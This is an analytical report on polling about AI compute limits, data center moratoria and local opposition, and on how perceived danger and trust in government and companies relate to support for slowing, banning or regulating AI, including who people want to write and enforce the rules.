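Polls can measure support for three kinds of limits on computing power, and support for one does not imply support for the others. A cap on training computation would forbid developers to train a model with more than a set amount of computing, even in an existing data center. A halt to construction would stop new data centers, but companies could still use their existing chips to train more powerful models. Local opposition is to a data center near a person's home, and someone can oppose that while wanting the same data center built elsewhere.

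Direct evidence on support for caps on computing power is scarce. Neither the AI Policy Institute's 2026 questionnaire nor the other polls discussed here included a question about a computation threshold or the tracking of chips. The closest result is the nearly two-thirds support that Anthis and colleagues found in 2023 for banning data centers large enough to train AI smarter than humans. That question connected the restriction to the danger, but it left out the need for a government to monitor who owns large numbers of chips and any downside for people who use AI.

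Pollsters have asked more often about halting AI data center construction. In March 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on it until Congress passes AI safety legislation. To support the bill, the announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes AI executives who said they would slow down if others did. The sponsors thus present the moratorium partly as a way to slow AI development.

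Heatmap, a news outlet that covers energy and climate, had Embold Research survey 4,118 registered voters in May 2026. A majority supported a national moratorium, including 66% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 55% of Republicans. Milltown Partners, which advises AI labs, found only 49% support and 16% opposition in a poll of nearly 7,000 Americans, reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). But 27% of its respondents said they neither supported nor opposed the halt. Among people who took a side, the Milltown figure becomes

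49 / (49 + 16) ≈ 75%

The same calculation for the Heatmap poll gives 66% to 78%, depending on party, so the two polls' results are fairly similar among people with an opinion.

Support was weaker in a Morning Consult poll that offered an attractive alternative. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (2026) reports that 45% wanted to stop building data centers to reduce electricity demand, while 38% wanted to keep building them and increase the electricity supply. Neither option mentioned AI safety. In Oregon, two-thirds of voters supported temporarily blocking new AI data centers (VanderHart, 2026).

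Opposition to a nearby data center is usually stronger, and it has grown quickly. In a series of Heatmap polls with the same wording, 42% were opposed in August 2025, 51% in February 2026 and about three-quarters in August 2026 (NationofChange, *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home*, 2026). In a March 2026 Gallup survey, about seven in ten opposed an AI data center in their area, more than opposed a nuclear plant (Washington Examiner, *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*, 2026). Milltown is an outlier, with 34% opposed and 38% in support. Its respondents were also more likely than Gallup's to say they would support one, so neutral answers don't explain the difference.

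Concern about dangerous AI probably isn't the main cause of the increase in local opposition to data centers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that this opposition rose 12 points between spring and summer 2026, while the share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI didn't change. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* reports an experiment in which 55% of people nationally opposed building data centers when the question mentioned AI, compared with 51% when it didn't. Many people may already associate data centers with AI, in which case mentioning it would add little.

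Electricity seems to affect support for data centers more than mentioning AI does. Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, reported in *NEW POLLING* (2026) that voters supported data centers powered by clean energy by 25 points and opposed those powered by fossil fuels by 16. That is a 41-point difference in net support, compared with 6 points for mentioning AI in the Change Research experiment. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of opponents of a local data center cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. But Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so opponents couldn't cite worries about AI itself.

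In the Milltown poll, only 8% of people who opposed data centers knew of one near their home. Some may have been objecting to the AI industry in the only way the question allowed. If so, local opposition would be a little more relevant to AI policy than the stated reasons suggest.

Public opposition to data centers already limits the supply of computing power, whatever its motive. Seattle has temporarily banned new data centers (Axios, *Seattle data center ban mirrors wider AI backlash*, 2026), and Montgomery County in Maryland has adopted an 18-month moratorium. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) estimates that public opposition has stalled or blocked projects worth more than $100 billion. These results suggest that many people would tolerate a severe limit on the industry, but they don't show that the same people want less powerful AI. Some of the support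 would probably disappear if data centers stopped affecting electricity bills.

### Data centers with and without guardrails

The AI Policy Institute tried to connect data centers and AI rules by asking voters about both at once. It gave them three pairs of options for their own community.

| Options | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow data centers with no AI rules, or allow none | 21% | 57% | 22% |
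| Allow them with no AI rules, or allow them with guardrails | 6% | 73% | 20% |
| Allow none, or allow them with guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

Support for the local ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included guardrails, so at least a third of the people who chose the ban the first time did not choose it again. For the institute's ban on more powerful AI, at least two-thirds did not. The local ban apparently kept more of its supporters, as one would expect if many of them object to the building and not only to the lack of AI rules.

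The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* overstates these results. It refers to "majority support" for a data center with guardrails, although only 47% chose one over having none. It also presents the large majorities in the second pair as voters who would accept a regulated data center. Both options in that pair allowed data centers, so respondents who wanted none had to pick an option they disliked or answer "not sure". In the second pair, 73% preferred guardrails, and in the third, 38% chose to allow no data centers. These shares add up to 111%, so at least 11% of respondents gave both answers.

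The 19-point drop also cannot be attributed to safety rules alone. The guardrails "could include" job protections such as retraining, as well as safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules and protections against extreme risks. Job protections may well have been popular in their own right. Public Citizen cites a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which almost 75% of Americans wanted government action to prevent job losses from AI. The order of the options may also have contributed, since the ban came second in the first pair and first in the third.

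None of the listed guardrails would lower electricity bills, save water or reduce noise, the complaints Quinnipiac asked about. Some voters may have cared more about AI safety or jobs than about these local problems, while others may have assumed that a regulated project would be better run in general. A conjoint experiment could separate these explanations by varying the safety rules, job protections and electricity costs independently.

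## How perceived danger and trust combine to predict support

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) tested whether perceived danger and trust predict who supports slowing AI development or banning some of it. Perceived danger was the strongest predictor by a wide margin. Trust in government had a weaker, more puzzling association with support, positive in the regression but close to zero in the raw data.

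### What the study measured

Bullock and colleagues used the survey of 1,099 American adults that Anthis and colleagues ran between May and July 2023. The respondents came from commercial panels and closely matched the census on age, sex, education, race, income and region. They were not a probability sample, but a panel's flaws usually distort percentages more than they distort the relationships between answers.

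The researchers averaged related questions into six indexes, each running from 1 to 7.

| Index | What respondents rated | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Support for slowing | Public campaigns to slow AI development; government regulation that slows it; opposition to such regulation (scored in reverse) | 4.79 |
| Support for bans | Bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centers large enough to train it, and on sentient AI | 4.71 |
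| Perceived risk | AI is likely to cause human extinction; AI may harm me, people in the USA, and future generations | 4.56 |
| Trust in government | Trust in governments as part of the AI system; whether they can effectively enforce rules on AI; whether they have the power to regulate it | 4.24 |
| Trust in AI companies | Trust in companies; whether they put safety over profits; whether an AI's creators can control all its versions | 3.34 |
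| Trust in AI technologies | Trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI | 3.91 |

The slowing index includes a public campaign, which is not coercive. The index for trust in government is also an odd mix of one direct question about trust and two questions about power. The trust question averaged 3.09, well below the midpoint of 4, but the power questions averaged 4.79 and 4.84, which raised the index.

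### The three steps of the regression

Bullock and colleagues added predictors in three steps. They began with age, sex, income, education, race, political orientation and how often people encountered AI or news about it. These explained 8% of the variance in support for slowing and 6% for bans. Adding the three trust indexes raised the figures to 28% and 20%, and adding perceived risk raised both to 46%.

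This order makes perceived risk look less important than it is, because a predictor that enters last gets credit only for what the others have left unexplained. One can see this by squaring the raw correlations, which gives the share of variance that perceived risk explains alone:

0.60² = 36% for slowing, and 0.64² ≈ 41% for bans.

All the other predictors together therefore add only about ten points for slowing and five for bans.

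| Predictor | Correlation with slowing | Correlation with bans | Full model, slowing | Full model, bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government, three questions | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in government, one question | −0.28 | −0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.26 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.46 | −0.38 | −0.18 | −0.16 |

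The full-model columns show standardized coefficients. The row for a single trust question comes from a separate regression, which Bullock and colleagues ran as a check.

A standard deviation of perceived risk is about 1.6 points on the original scale. Two people who differ by that much, but are alike on everything else in the model, would on average differ by 0.8 points in support for slowing and almost one point in support for bans. If they instead differed by a standard deviation in trust in government, their support would differ by about a quarter of a point or less.

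Part of this contrast may arise because the risk questions form a more reliable index than the questions on government. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people answer related questions consistently, is 0.88 for the four risk questions but only 0.64 for the three on government. A noisier index usually predicts less well, even if the underlying attitude matters just as much.

People who trusted AI companies more supported bans less, but this association disappeared once perceived risk was added to the model. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust may reduce support mainly by lowering perceived risk. Seeing AI as dangerous could also make people trust the companies less.

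### Why the association with trust in government is hidden

The government index has a correlation of −0.05 with support for slowing, so people who score high on it are no more supportive than people who score low. But its coefficient in the second step of the regression is 0.23, and Bullock and colleagues conclude that people with more trust in government favor regulation.

The two results are compatible because people who trust government also tend to trust AI companies. The correlation between the two kinds of trust is 0.50. Trust in companies goes with less support for slowing, at −0.41, so in the raw data it cancels whatever support goes with trust in government. A regression separates them by comparing people whose trust in companies is equal. With only these two predictors, the standardized coefficient for government trust is

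b = (r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ is the correlation between government trust and support, r₂ the correlation between company trust and support, and r₁₂ the correlation between the two kinds of trust. With the published figures this becomes

b = (−0.05 + 0.41 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.21

Trust in companies correlates at −0.41 with support and at 0.50 with trust in government. If government trust were related to support only through trust in companies, its correlation with support would be −0.41 × 0.50, or about −0.2. The actual correlation is close to zero, so people who trust government are more supportive than their trust in companies would suggest. The denominator rescales this difference because a quarter of the variation in government trust overlaps with trust in companies. Adding trust in AI technologies to the same calculation gives 0.23, which matches the published coefficient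 even without the demographic predictors.

This is a legitimate statistical effect called suppression. The coefficient describes people who trust government more than their trust in companies and AI would predict. Support for slowing AI would therefore not necessarily rise if Americans came to trust their institutions more. If trust in companies rose too, as the correlation suggests it might, the two changes could cancel out.

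The check with a single question makes the puzzle sharper. People who said they trusted governments were clearly less supportive of slowing (−0.28) and of bans (−0.20). Holding trust in companies fixed brings the association with slowing only to zero:

(−0.28 + 0.41 × 0.68) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0

The coefficient turns positive only when trust in AI technologies is also held fixed. In the full model it is 0.08 for both outcomes, which is statistically significant but small. Bullock and colleagues are right that it remains positive in the check, but for slowing it is only half as large.

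The rest of the index's effect probably comes from the two questions about power. The published correlations and standard deviations imply that the average of those two questions correlates at about +0.07 with support for slowing and +0.08 with support for bans. The index therefore combines a negative association for trust with a slightly positive one for power. A person can think that governments are able to regulate AI without trusting them to do it well. The coefficient of 0.16 may partly mean that people are more willing to support rules they think a government could enforce. Bullock and colleagues warn against applying the result to trust in government more broadly.

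### Whether perceived danger causes support

The survey measured everything once, in the same questionnaire, so its coefficients for perceived risk can't show that making people one standard deviation more worried would raise support for bans by 0.59 standard deviations.

Some of the questions nearly restate each other. Harm is the obvious reason to ban AI smarter than humans, so supporters of a ban will find it hard to deny that AI may harm future generations. Someone who doubts that an AI's creators can control all its versions counts as distrusting companies, but could equally count as perceiving a risk. When two questions measure nearly the same attitude, a high correlation between them mostly shows that people answer consistently.

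Agreement bias probably adds to the correlation between perceived risk and support for bans. In all the risk and ban questions, agreeing meant more worry or more restriction, so people who tend to agree with any statement would score high on both indexes. This bias should affect the slowing index less, because one of its three statements opposes regulation. This may partly explain why perceived risk predicts support for bans better than support for slowing.

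Two of the statements give a rough estimate of the bias toward agreeing. On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 4.90 for supporting regulation that slows AI and 3.40 for opposing it. Reversing the scale turns 3.40 into 8 − 3.40 = 4.60. If respondents had no tendency to agree, the two figures should be about the same, so the 0.3-point gap suggests a modest bias on average. Individuals may differ much more in how strongly they tend to agree, and those differences are what would inflate a correlation.

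Bullock and colleagues used a standard test for this kind of problem, which checks whether a single underlying factor dominates the answers. One factor accounted for 37% of the variance, below the conventional limit of 50%. They acknowledge that the test can't rule out bias and that only data from an independent source would remove it. They also chose their hypotheses for a dataset that already existed, so they couldn't register them in advance.

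Changes over time offer a weak test of whether perceived danger increases support. Anthis and colleagues asked some of the same questions in late 2021 and again in April and May 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share who thought AI may harm people in the USA rose from 64.5% to 70.4%, while support for banning sentient AI rose from 57.7% to 61.5%. We would expect both to rise if perceived danger increases support. But the comparison covers only two points in time, and the rise in support for the ban narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of questions tested.

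### Evidence from later surveys and other countries

The 2023 data come from a time when most people had barely used a chatbot, so the pattern may not have lasted. There still seems to be no exact replication with slowing and bans as outcomes. The closest substitute is Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents said whether they saw AI as an opportunity or a risk to society, and how far they agreed that AI "requires regulation".

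With other characteristics held fixed, people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on the seven-point regulation scale than people who saw it as an opportunity. That gap between opposite ends of opinion is about 0.39 standard deviations, smaller than the 0.49 associated with a single standard deviation of perceived risk in the American data. The seven-country model explains only 15% of the variance, compared with 46% for the American model. Oddly, people at the midpoint were 0.21 points less supportive than those who saw AI as an opportunity. Some of them may have had no view on AI and chosen the middle of both scales.

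Trust mattered even less. Neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms significantly predicted support in the main model, and the coefficient for firms was slightly positive, the opposite of what Bullock and colleagues found. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a person who trusts AI companies can easily agree that AI requires some regulation, which doesn't threaten to stop the companies' work as slowing or banning AI does. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* describes general support for governing AI alongside low to middling trust in companies and governments, so high trust is evidently not a precondition for that support.

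Lundgren and Tallberg label this analysis exploratory and did not plan it before collecting the data, but they did register another test in advance. They showed respondents pairs of proposals that varied at random in who would make the rules, at what level, and whether the aim was safety or innovation. Respondents chose a proposal about 12 percentage points more often when it aimed at safety, and this preference was stronger among those who saw AI as a risk. A habit of agreeing can't explain this result, because respondents had to choose between two proposals. The test is good evidence that question format doesn't fully explain the link between perceived danger and policy views, but it doesn't show that one causes the other.

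In the same experiment, people with more trust in government more strongly preferred rules made by governments over rules made by companies. Trust may be more closely related to who people want to regulate AI than to whether they want it regulated.

German data help explain why perceived danger predicts some kinds of support much better than others. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed a June 2023 telephone survey of a probability sample of 1,506 people aged 14 and over. In the survey, 90% wanted legal requirements for AI. The paper used a Bayesian network, a model that estimates how the probability of each answer depends on other answers. In this network, fear that AI will become uncontrollable leads to a view of the European Union's AI rules, and that view leads to support for legal requirements.

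Of the people who strongly feared losing control of AI, 48% thought the EU rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly rejected the fear. Fear was a much weaker predictor of support for having any legal requirements, because almost everyone supported them. Combining the published probabilities that link fear to views of the EU rules, and those views to support for legal requirements, gives support of about 91% among the most fearful and 88% among the least.

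Across the three studies, perceived danger predicts support more strongly as the measure becomes more severe. It barely predicts support for having some legal requirements, predicts agreement that AI requires regulation somewhat better, and strongly predicts support for slowing AI development and for bans. The comparison is loose, since the surveys also differ in country, year and question format. Asking the same people about mild and severe measures and comparing the coefficients would be a better test.

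Even people who see a danger may not want a ban. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) report a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults about AI that could perceive and feel. In the survey, 59% agreed that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI, and 14% disagreed. But only 31% thought governments should ban them, while 41% disagreed. Far more, 66%, supported immediate regulation. Each respondent saw a random half of the statements, so many of those asked about the danger were not asked about a ban.

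The 31% is also hard to reconcile with the 69.5% who supported banning sentient AI in the survey that Bullock and colleagues used. Dreksler and colleagues let people answer "I don't know", and their survey was about the nature of AI minds, whereas the other asked many questions about risk. These differences may explain some of the gap, but its size is still a concern. Sentient AI makes up a third of the ban index, so the index partly depends on an opinion that seems to vary greatly with how pollsters ask about it.

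A comparison of voters and experts is consistent with the regression results. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts about 18 possible harms. Voters rated the harms as more likely and more serious than the experts did, and more of them wanted slower development. However, the experts also make their living from AI and differ from voters in many other ways, and only 120 of the 8,000 invited took part.

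Their study measured the likelihood of harm separately from its severity, and the gap between voters and experts was about twice as large for severity as for likelihood. Bullock and colleagues mostly asked whether AI would or might cause harm, and asked little about how bad the harm would be. Their index therefore can't show whether people support bans because they expect harm or because they think even a small chance of catastrophe is too much.

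How trust in AI itself relates to support also seems to depend on the measure. In the American regression, it predicted less support for both slowing and bans. But *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval*, a study of AI tools that help doctors make decisions, found that people who were more comfortable with one such tool were also more likely to want the agency to approve it. People who want to use a technology have reason to oppose losing it and to want someone to check it, so those who like AI might support licensing but not a ban.

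### Age, sex and the use of AI

Older Americans were somewhat more supportive of both slowing and bans. The coefficients for age in the full model are 0.09 and 0.08, much smaller than those for perceived risk. They had almost disappeared when trust entered the model, which suggests that older people were more supportive largely because they trusted AI and its makers less. But they returned when perceived risk entered. This can happen only if older people saw less danger than younger people with the same levels of trust, and the change in the coefficient implies a standardized association of

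(0.03 − 0.09) / 0.49 ≈ −0.12

between age and perceived risk. It fits the Annenberg result from 2026, in which adults under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to expect AI to harm the country. Older people seem to support restrictions more than their own sense of danger would lead one to expect.

The age difference was larger in the seven-country survey. People aged 65 and over scored 0.60 points higher on the need for regulation than those under 35, a gap nearly as large as that between people who saw risk and people who saw opportunity. Age hardly mattered in Germany, but support there was 90%, which left little room for age groups to differ. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews surveys of general attitudes that are consistent with an age gap, citing studies from the United Kingdom, Australia and Serbia in which younger people were more accepting of AI.

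American women supported slowing and bans more than men did, with coefficients of 0.14 and 0.17 before the model included trust and perceived risk, and 0.06 and 0.11 after. More than half of the difference on slowing, and about a third of the difference on bans, is thus associated with differences in trust and perceived danger. The seven-country survey found no sex difference and the German survey found almost none, perhaps because both asked about regulation in general.

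People who encountered AI more often were less supportive of slowing it (a correlation of −0.21) and slightly less supportive of bans (−0.12). The association with slowing disappears once trust is held fixed. People who encountered AI more often also trusted it more (0.49), but the survey data can't establish whether using AI makes people trust it or whether people who already trust it use it more. The measure of encounters also includes how often people see news or stories about AI.

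One number in the paper's main table contradicts this finding, but it is almost certainly a copying error. The table lists a coefficient of 0.16 for exposure to AI in the full model for slowing, which would mean that frequent contact raises support. That coefficient and its test statistic are identical to those for trust in government. In the regression with a single trust question, the coefficient for exposure is −0.03 and not significant.

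In the seven-country survey, people who answered three factual questions about AI correctly scored 0.26 points higher on the need for regulation. The most educated group scored 0.66 points higher than the least educated, a slightly larger gap than the one for perceived risk. In the American data, education did not predict support for slowing AI or for bans. Educated people may be more familiar with the general case for regulating a new technology without being any keener to stop it. Something similar might explain why Verasight found that more politically engaged Americans were more likely to favor AI regulation.

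## Demand for rules from institutions people distrust

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, yet most doubt that their government can regulate it effectively. These views conflict less than they appear to, partly because many people seem to distrust the government for doing too little about AI. Pollsters have asked much more about which rules people want and who should write them than about who should enforce them.

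### Confidence in government and companies

In February 2026 Pew surveyed 5,119 adults from its probability panel. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly.

Other polls have found about as many people in favor of more regulation. In a survey that began on the same day as Pew's, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. In October, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, but 57% of its respondents who said they love AI also wanted more regulation.

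If the Pew and Annenberg results describe the same public, at least

67 + 65 − 100 = 32%

of adults both lack confidence in the government and think it has done too little. The figure would be about 44% if the two opinions were unrelated. For Democrats the minimum is 51%, and for Republicans it is 14%.

Republicans were more skeptical than Democrats in 2024, but Democrats are now the more skeptical party, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Both groups include independents who lean toward the party.

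| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

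Between the two surveys, Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president. By March 2025, two months into his term, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively (Anderson and Bishop 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). The question named the country rather than its government, so the percentages aren't comparable with those in the table, but Republicans had clearly replaced Democrats as the more trusting party by then. Democrats trusted the European Union more, at 54%, than their own country.

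Distrust of companies also rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans, though these changes were smaller. The companies had not changed hands, so people may have come to see the AI industry as close to the administration.

### Why people want rules from a government they distrust

The change of president explains the swing between the parties better than it explains the overall level of distrust. Each party's supporters had more confidence in the government when their party held the White House, by nine points among Republicans and 20 among Democrats. But even then, most of them lacked confidence.

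Democrats now want more federal regulation than Republicans do, although they would be expected to want less if demand for rules, like trust, depended on who was in office. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought government had done too little. A survey that followed the same people through a change of president could show whether they still want rules as their trust falls.

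Another possibility is that people accept a regulator they distrust because they distrust AI companies even more. Pew's figures give this little support, since in 2026 Democrats and Republicans both had less confidence in the government than in companies. Only Democrats in 2024 fit the explanation. However, Pew asked about confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively and in companies to develop it responsibly, and people may think the government's task is harder.

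Asking people to choose directly between government and companies is a better test. Voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute preferred government-led to company-led safety standards by 62% to 24%. But people don't necessarily trust the government more for every purpose. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a 2020 study by Zhang and Dafoe in which Americans trusted government institutions less than technology companies to develop AI, and trusted the military and university researchers most.

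People may also want rules in principle but doubt that officials are competent. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) cites an early 2026 Fox News poll in which 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to "properly regulate" AI. Yet in May, 77% told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation.

The Program for Public Consultation gave respondents arguments for and against a mandatory government test for AI that makes important decisions in fields such as health care and hiring. Majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against it convincing, including the argument that the private sector can address risks faster than government. Larger majorities, 77% to 84%, found the arguments for it convincing, and most Democrats and Republicans favored the test. Many respondents evidently accepted a criticism of government and still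 wanted it to act.

Some of the apparent conflict may come from the word "effectively" in Pew's question. A person who thinks the government is too lenient with AI companies has reason both to want more regulation and to doubt that this government will regulate effectively. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought the administration and Congress weren't taking AI's risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations.

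In the AP-NORC poll of the same month, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. A Utah teacher complained to Ortutay and Sanders that the government was going to let companies do whatever they wanted. Her objection was to the government's unwillingness to regulate rather than its inability. The 2023 data that Bullock and colleagues analyzed also fit this reading, because respondents rated governments' power to regulate AI well above their own trust in governments.

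This last explanation accounts for the most evidence, including the fact that the party with less confidence in the government wants more regulation. Pew could test it by asking people who lack confidence in the government whether they expect the rules to be too weak, too strict or badly enforced.

### Whom people would put in charge

Americans don't agree on who should regulate AI, and their answers depend heavily on the list a pollster offers.

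| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | Tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, president 11%, no regulation about 10% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Which level of government should take the lead | Federal 52%, state 15%, not sure 33% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Who should have a great deal of responsibility | Tech industry 54%, federal government 51%, state governments 39% |
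| Navigator, October 2026 | The three most trusted to regulate AI | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organization 21%, none of those listed 17% |

The tech industry came first in the December Fox News poll only because the list split government into the states, Congress and the president, which together got 61%. Women and voters under 30 were more likely than others to want slower development, but women and younger voters also preferred that the industry monitor itself. Some of them may have meant that companies should be responsible for the problems they create, not that they trusted companies to monitor themselves without supervision.

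In the Annenberg survey, 78% of people who chose a level of government chose the federal government. The states drew much more support in the Fox News poll, perhaps because "Congress" and "the president" remind people of particular politicians.

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want the federal government to lead (57% to 47%), although Pew found that same month that Democrats had less confidence in it. People seem to distinguish between the level of government they want to lead and the officials now running it. *Common Ground 2026* (Program for Public Consultation, 2026), a survey of 11 competitive states and 28 House districts, also found broad agreement between the parties that the federal government should actively regulate AI.

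People prefer experts to politicians for decisions about AI. In a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. The top three choices were international scientific organizations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organizations, followed by the companies developing the technology. However, the companies were the top choice among people who scored lowest on the quiz about current AI.

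Navigator's respondents were much less enthusiastic about international bodies, with only 21% including one among their three choices when the example was an organization run by the United Nations. The word "scientific" may explain the difference. "Independent experts" also have an advantage over every real institution on these lists because they have no record to criticize. Someone would have to appoint the members of an actual expert regulator, and people might then judge the regulator by who appointed them.

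*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) reviews research on trust and argues that trust in companies, government regulators and scientific experts is not interchangeable. Low confidence in one institution is therefore a poor guide to confidence in another. The paper adds that people who distrust human institutions may find AI more attractive as a replacement. If many people think this way, distrust of government could reduce support for restricting AI, but the paper's data on 24 countries can't be used to test that.

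RAND Corporation researchers Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at six or higher, and 48% gave it a ten. Respondents then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership or no overseer.

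The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of the people who chose one of the six options picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a lack of opinion, but people could equally have chosen it because they distrusted all six.

Their regression offers some help. It estimates how the odds of choosing each overseer, compared with "none of the above", change with the importance a person gives to monitoring. The coefficients per point are 0.208 for a multinational partnership and 0.111 for the US government. For someone who rated monitoring at ten instead of five, the odds are higher by a factor of

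e^(5 × 0.208) ≈ 2.8 for a multinational partnership, and e^(5 × 0.111) ≈ 1.7 for the US government.

People who care more about oversight are thus more willing to name one of these two as an overseer. One would expect the opposite if most "none of the above" answers came from people who wanted strict oversight but trusted nobody to provide it.

The question has a weakness, though, because managing and operating AI is different from regulating it. Someone who wants private firms to run AI systems and the government to inspect them would have to choose only one.

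### The seven-country experiment

Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment gives the best evidence on how much people care who writes the rules. They recruited at least 2,000 adults in each country from online panels. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

Lundgren and Tallberg report that aiming the rules at safety had a 12-point effect. Having government authorities instead of technology firms write the rules had only about a quarter of that effect, roughly three points, and so did making the rules international instead of national.

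These figures understate the preferences somewhat. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same value for a given feature, so that feature couldn't affect the choice. In the other 57%, the gaps must have been

12 / 0.57 ≈ 21 points for safety, and 3 / 0.57 ≈ 5 points for government.

Respondents in the experiment chose safety over innovation by about 61% to 39% when the proposals differed in their aim, but government over firms by only about 53% to 47% when they differed in who would write the rules. The AI Policy Institute found a much larger margin for government, 62% to 24%, but its voters had only to consider who would write the rules. About four in ten respondents in the experiment also failed a demanding attention check, and careless answers would pull every result toward an even split.

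| Country | Government or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | Government | National |
| Germany | Government | International |
| India | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Government | International |
| United States | Government | No clear preference |

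The preference for safety was clear in five countries and weaker in India and China. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Brazilians and South Africans are more open to rules made by firms because their states are less equipped to govern complex technology. This would fit the idea that competence matters, but the experiment did not measure how competent people thought their governments were.

The preference for government was also less stable than the preference for safety. Respondents saw the three topics in random order, and compared with the first set of pairs, the preference for government was 4.0 points stronger in the second and 2.9 points stronger in the third. Since the overall effect was only about three points, the preference must have been close to zero in the first set. Perhaps people needed a few comparisons to form a view on who should write the rules.

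The preference was nearly nine points stronger among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. Even respondents with high trust in technology companies slightly preferred government.

When respondents rated each proposal separately, even proposals with the less popular features scored above the midpoint on average. People would apparently accept rules from a source other than their first choice. But the experiment varied who would develop the rules, and respondents may care more about who can punish a company for breaking them.

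### From writing the rules to enforcing them

Distrust is a bigger problem for an enforcer than for an adviser. If people distrust an organization that publishes safety ratings, they and developers can ignore the ratings, but a licensing body decides whether a model reaches the public. A pause leaves even more to officials, who have to determine which systems exceed the limit, inspect data centers, penalize violations and judge when developers have met the safety condition. A person can support a pause until AI is proven safe without wanting the current administration to decide what counts as proof.

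Distrustful people may also want opposite remedies. Those who expect officials to give in to AI companies may want a more independent regulator with stronger powers, while those who expect officials to punish political opponents may want a regulator with fewer powers, or no regulator. In Pew's question, both groups count as lacking confidence.

The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 provided a rough test of how people react when the government uses such power. Annenberg's summer interviews began four days later. The share who thought government had done too much to regulate AI stayed at 8% from the previous survey, while the share who thought it had done too little rose slightly, from 65% to 68%. Either the action didn't reduce support for regulation or most people hadn't heard about it.

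Bryson Gillette found that one in five adults trusted no one for guidance on AI safety. The figure was 30% among those very concerned about AI's long-term impact, and people who opposed continued development were also especially likely to trust no one. A pause could therefore lose some of its likeliest supporters once an enforcer was named. However, the question was only about guidance, and people who trust no one for that might still want someone to stop the companies.

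No published experiment seems to have randomly varied who enforces an otherwise identical AI rule. The closest polling evidence is a pair of AI Policy Institute questions about safety standards, one with a government approval board and one without, but neither offered a choice between enforcers.

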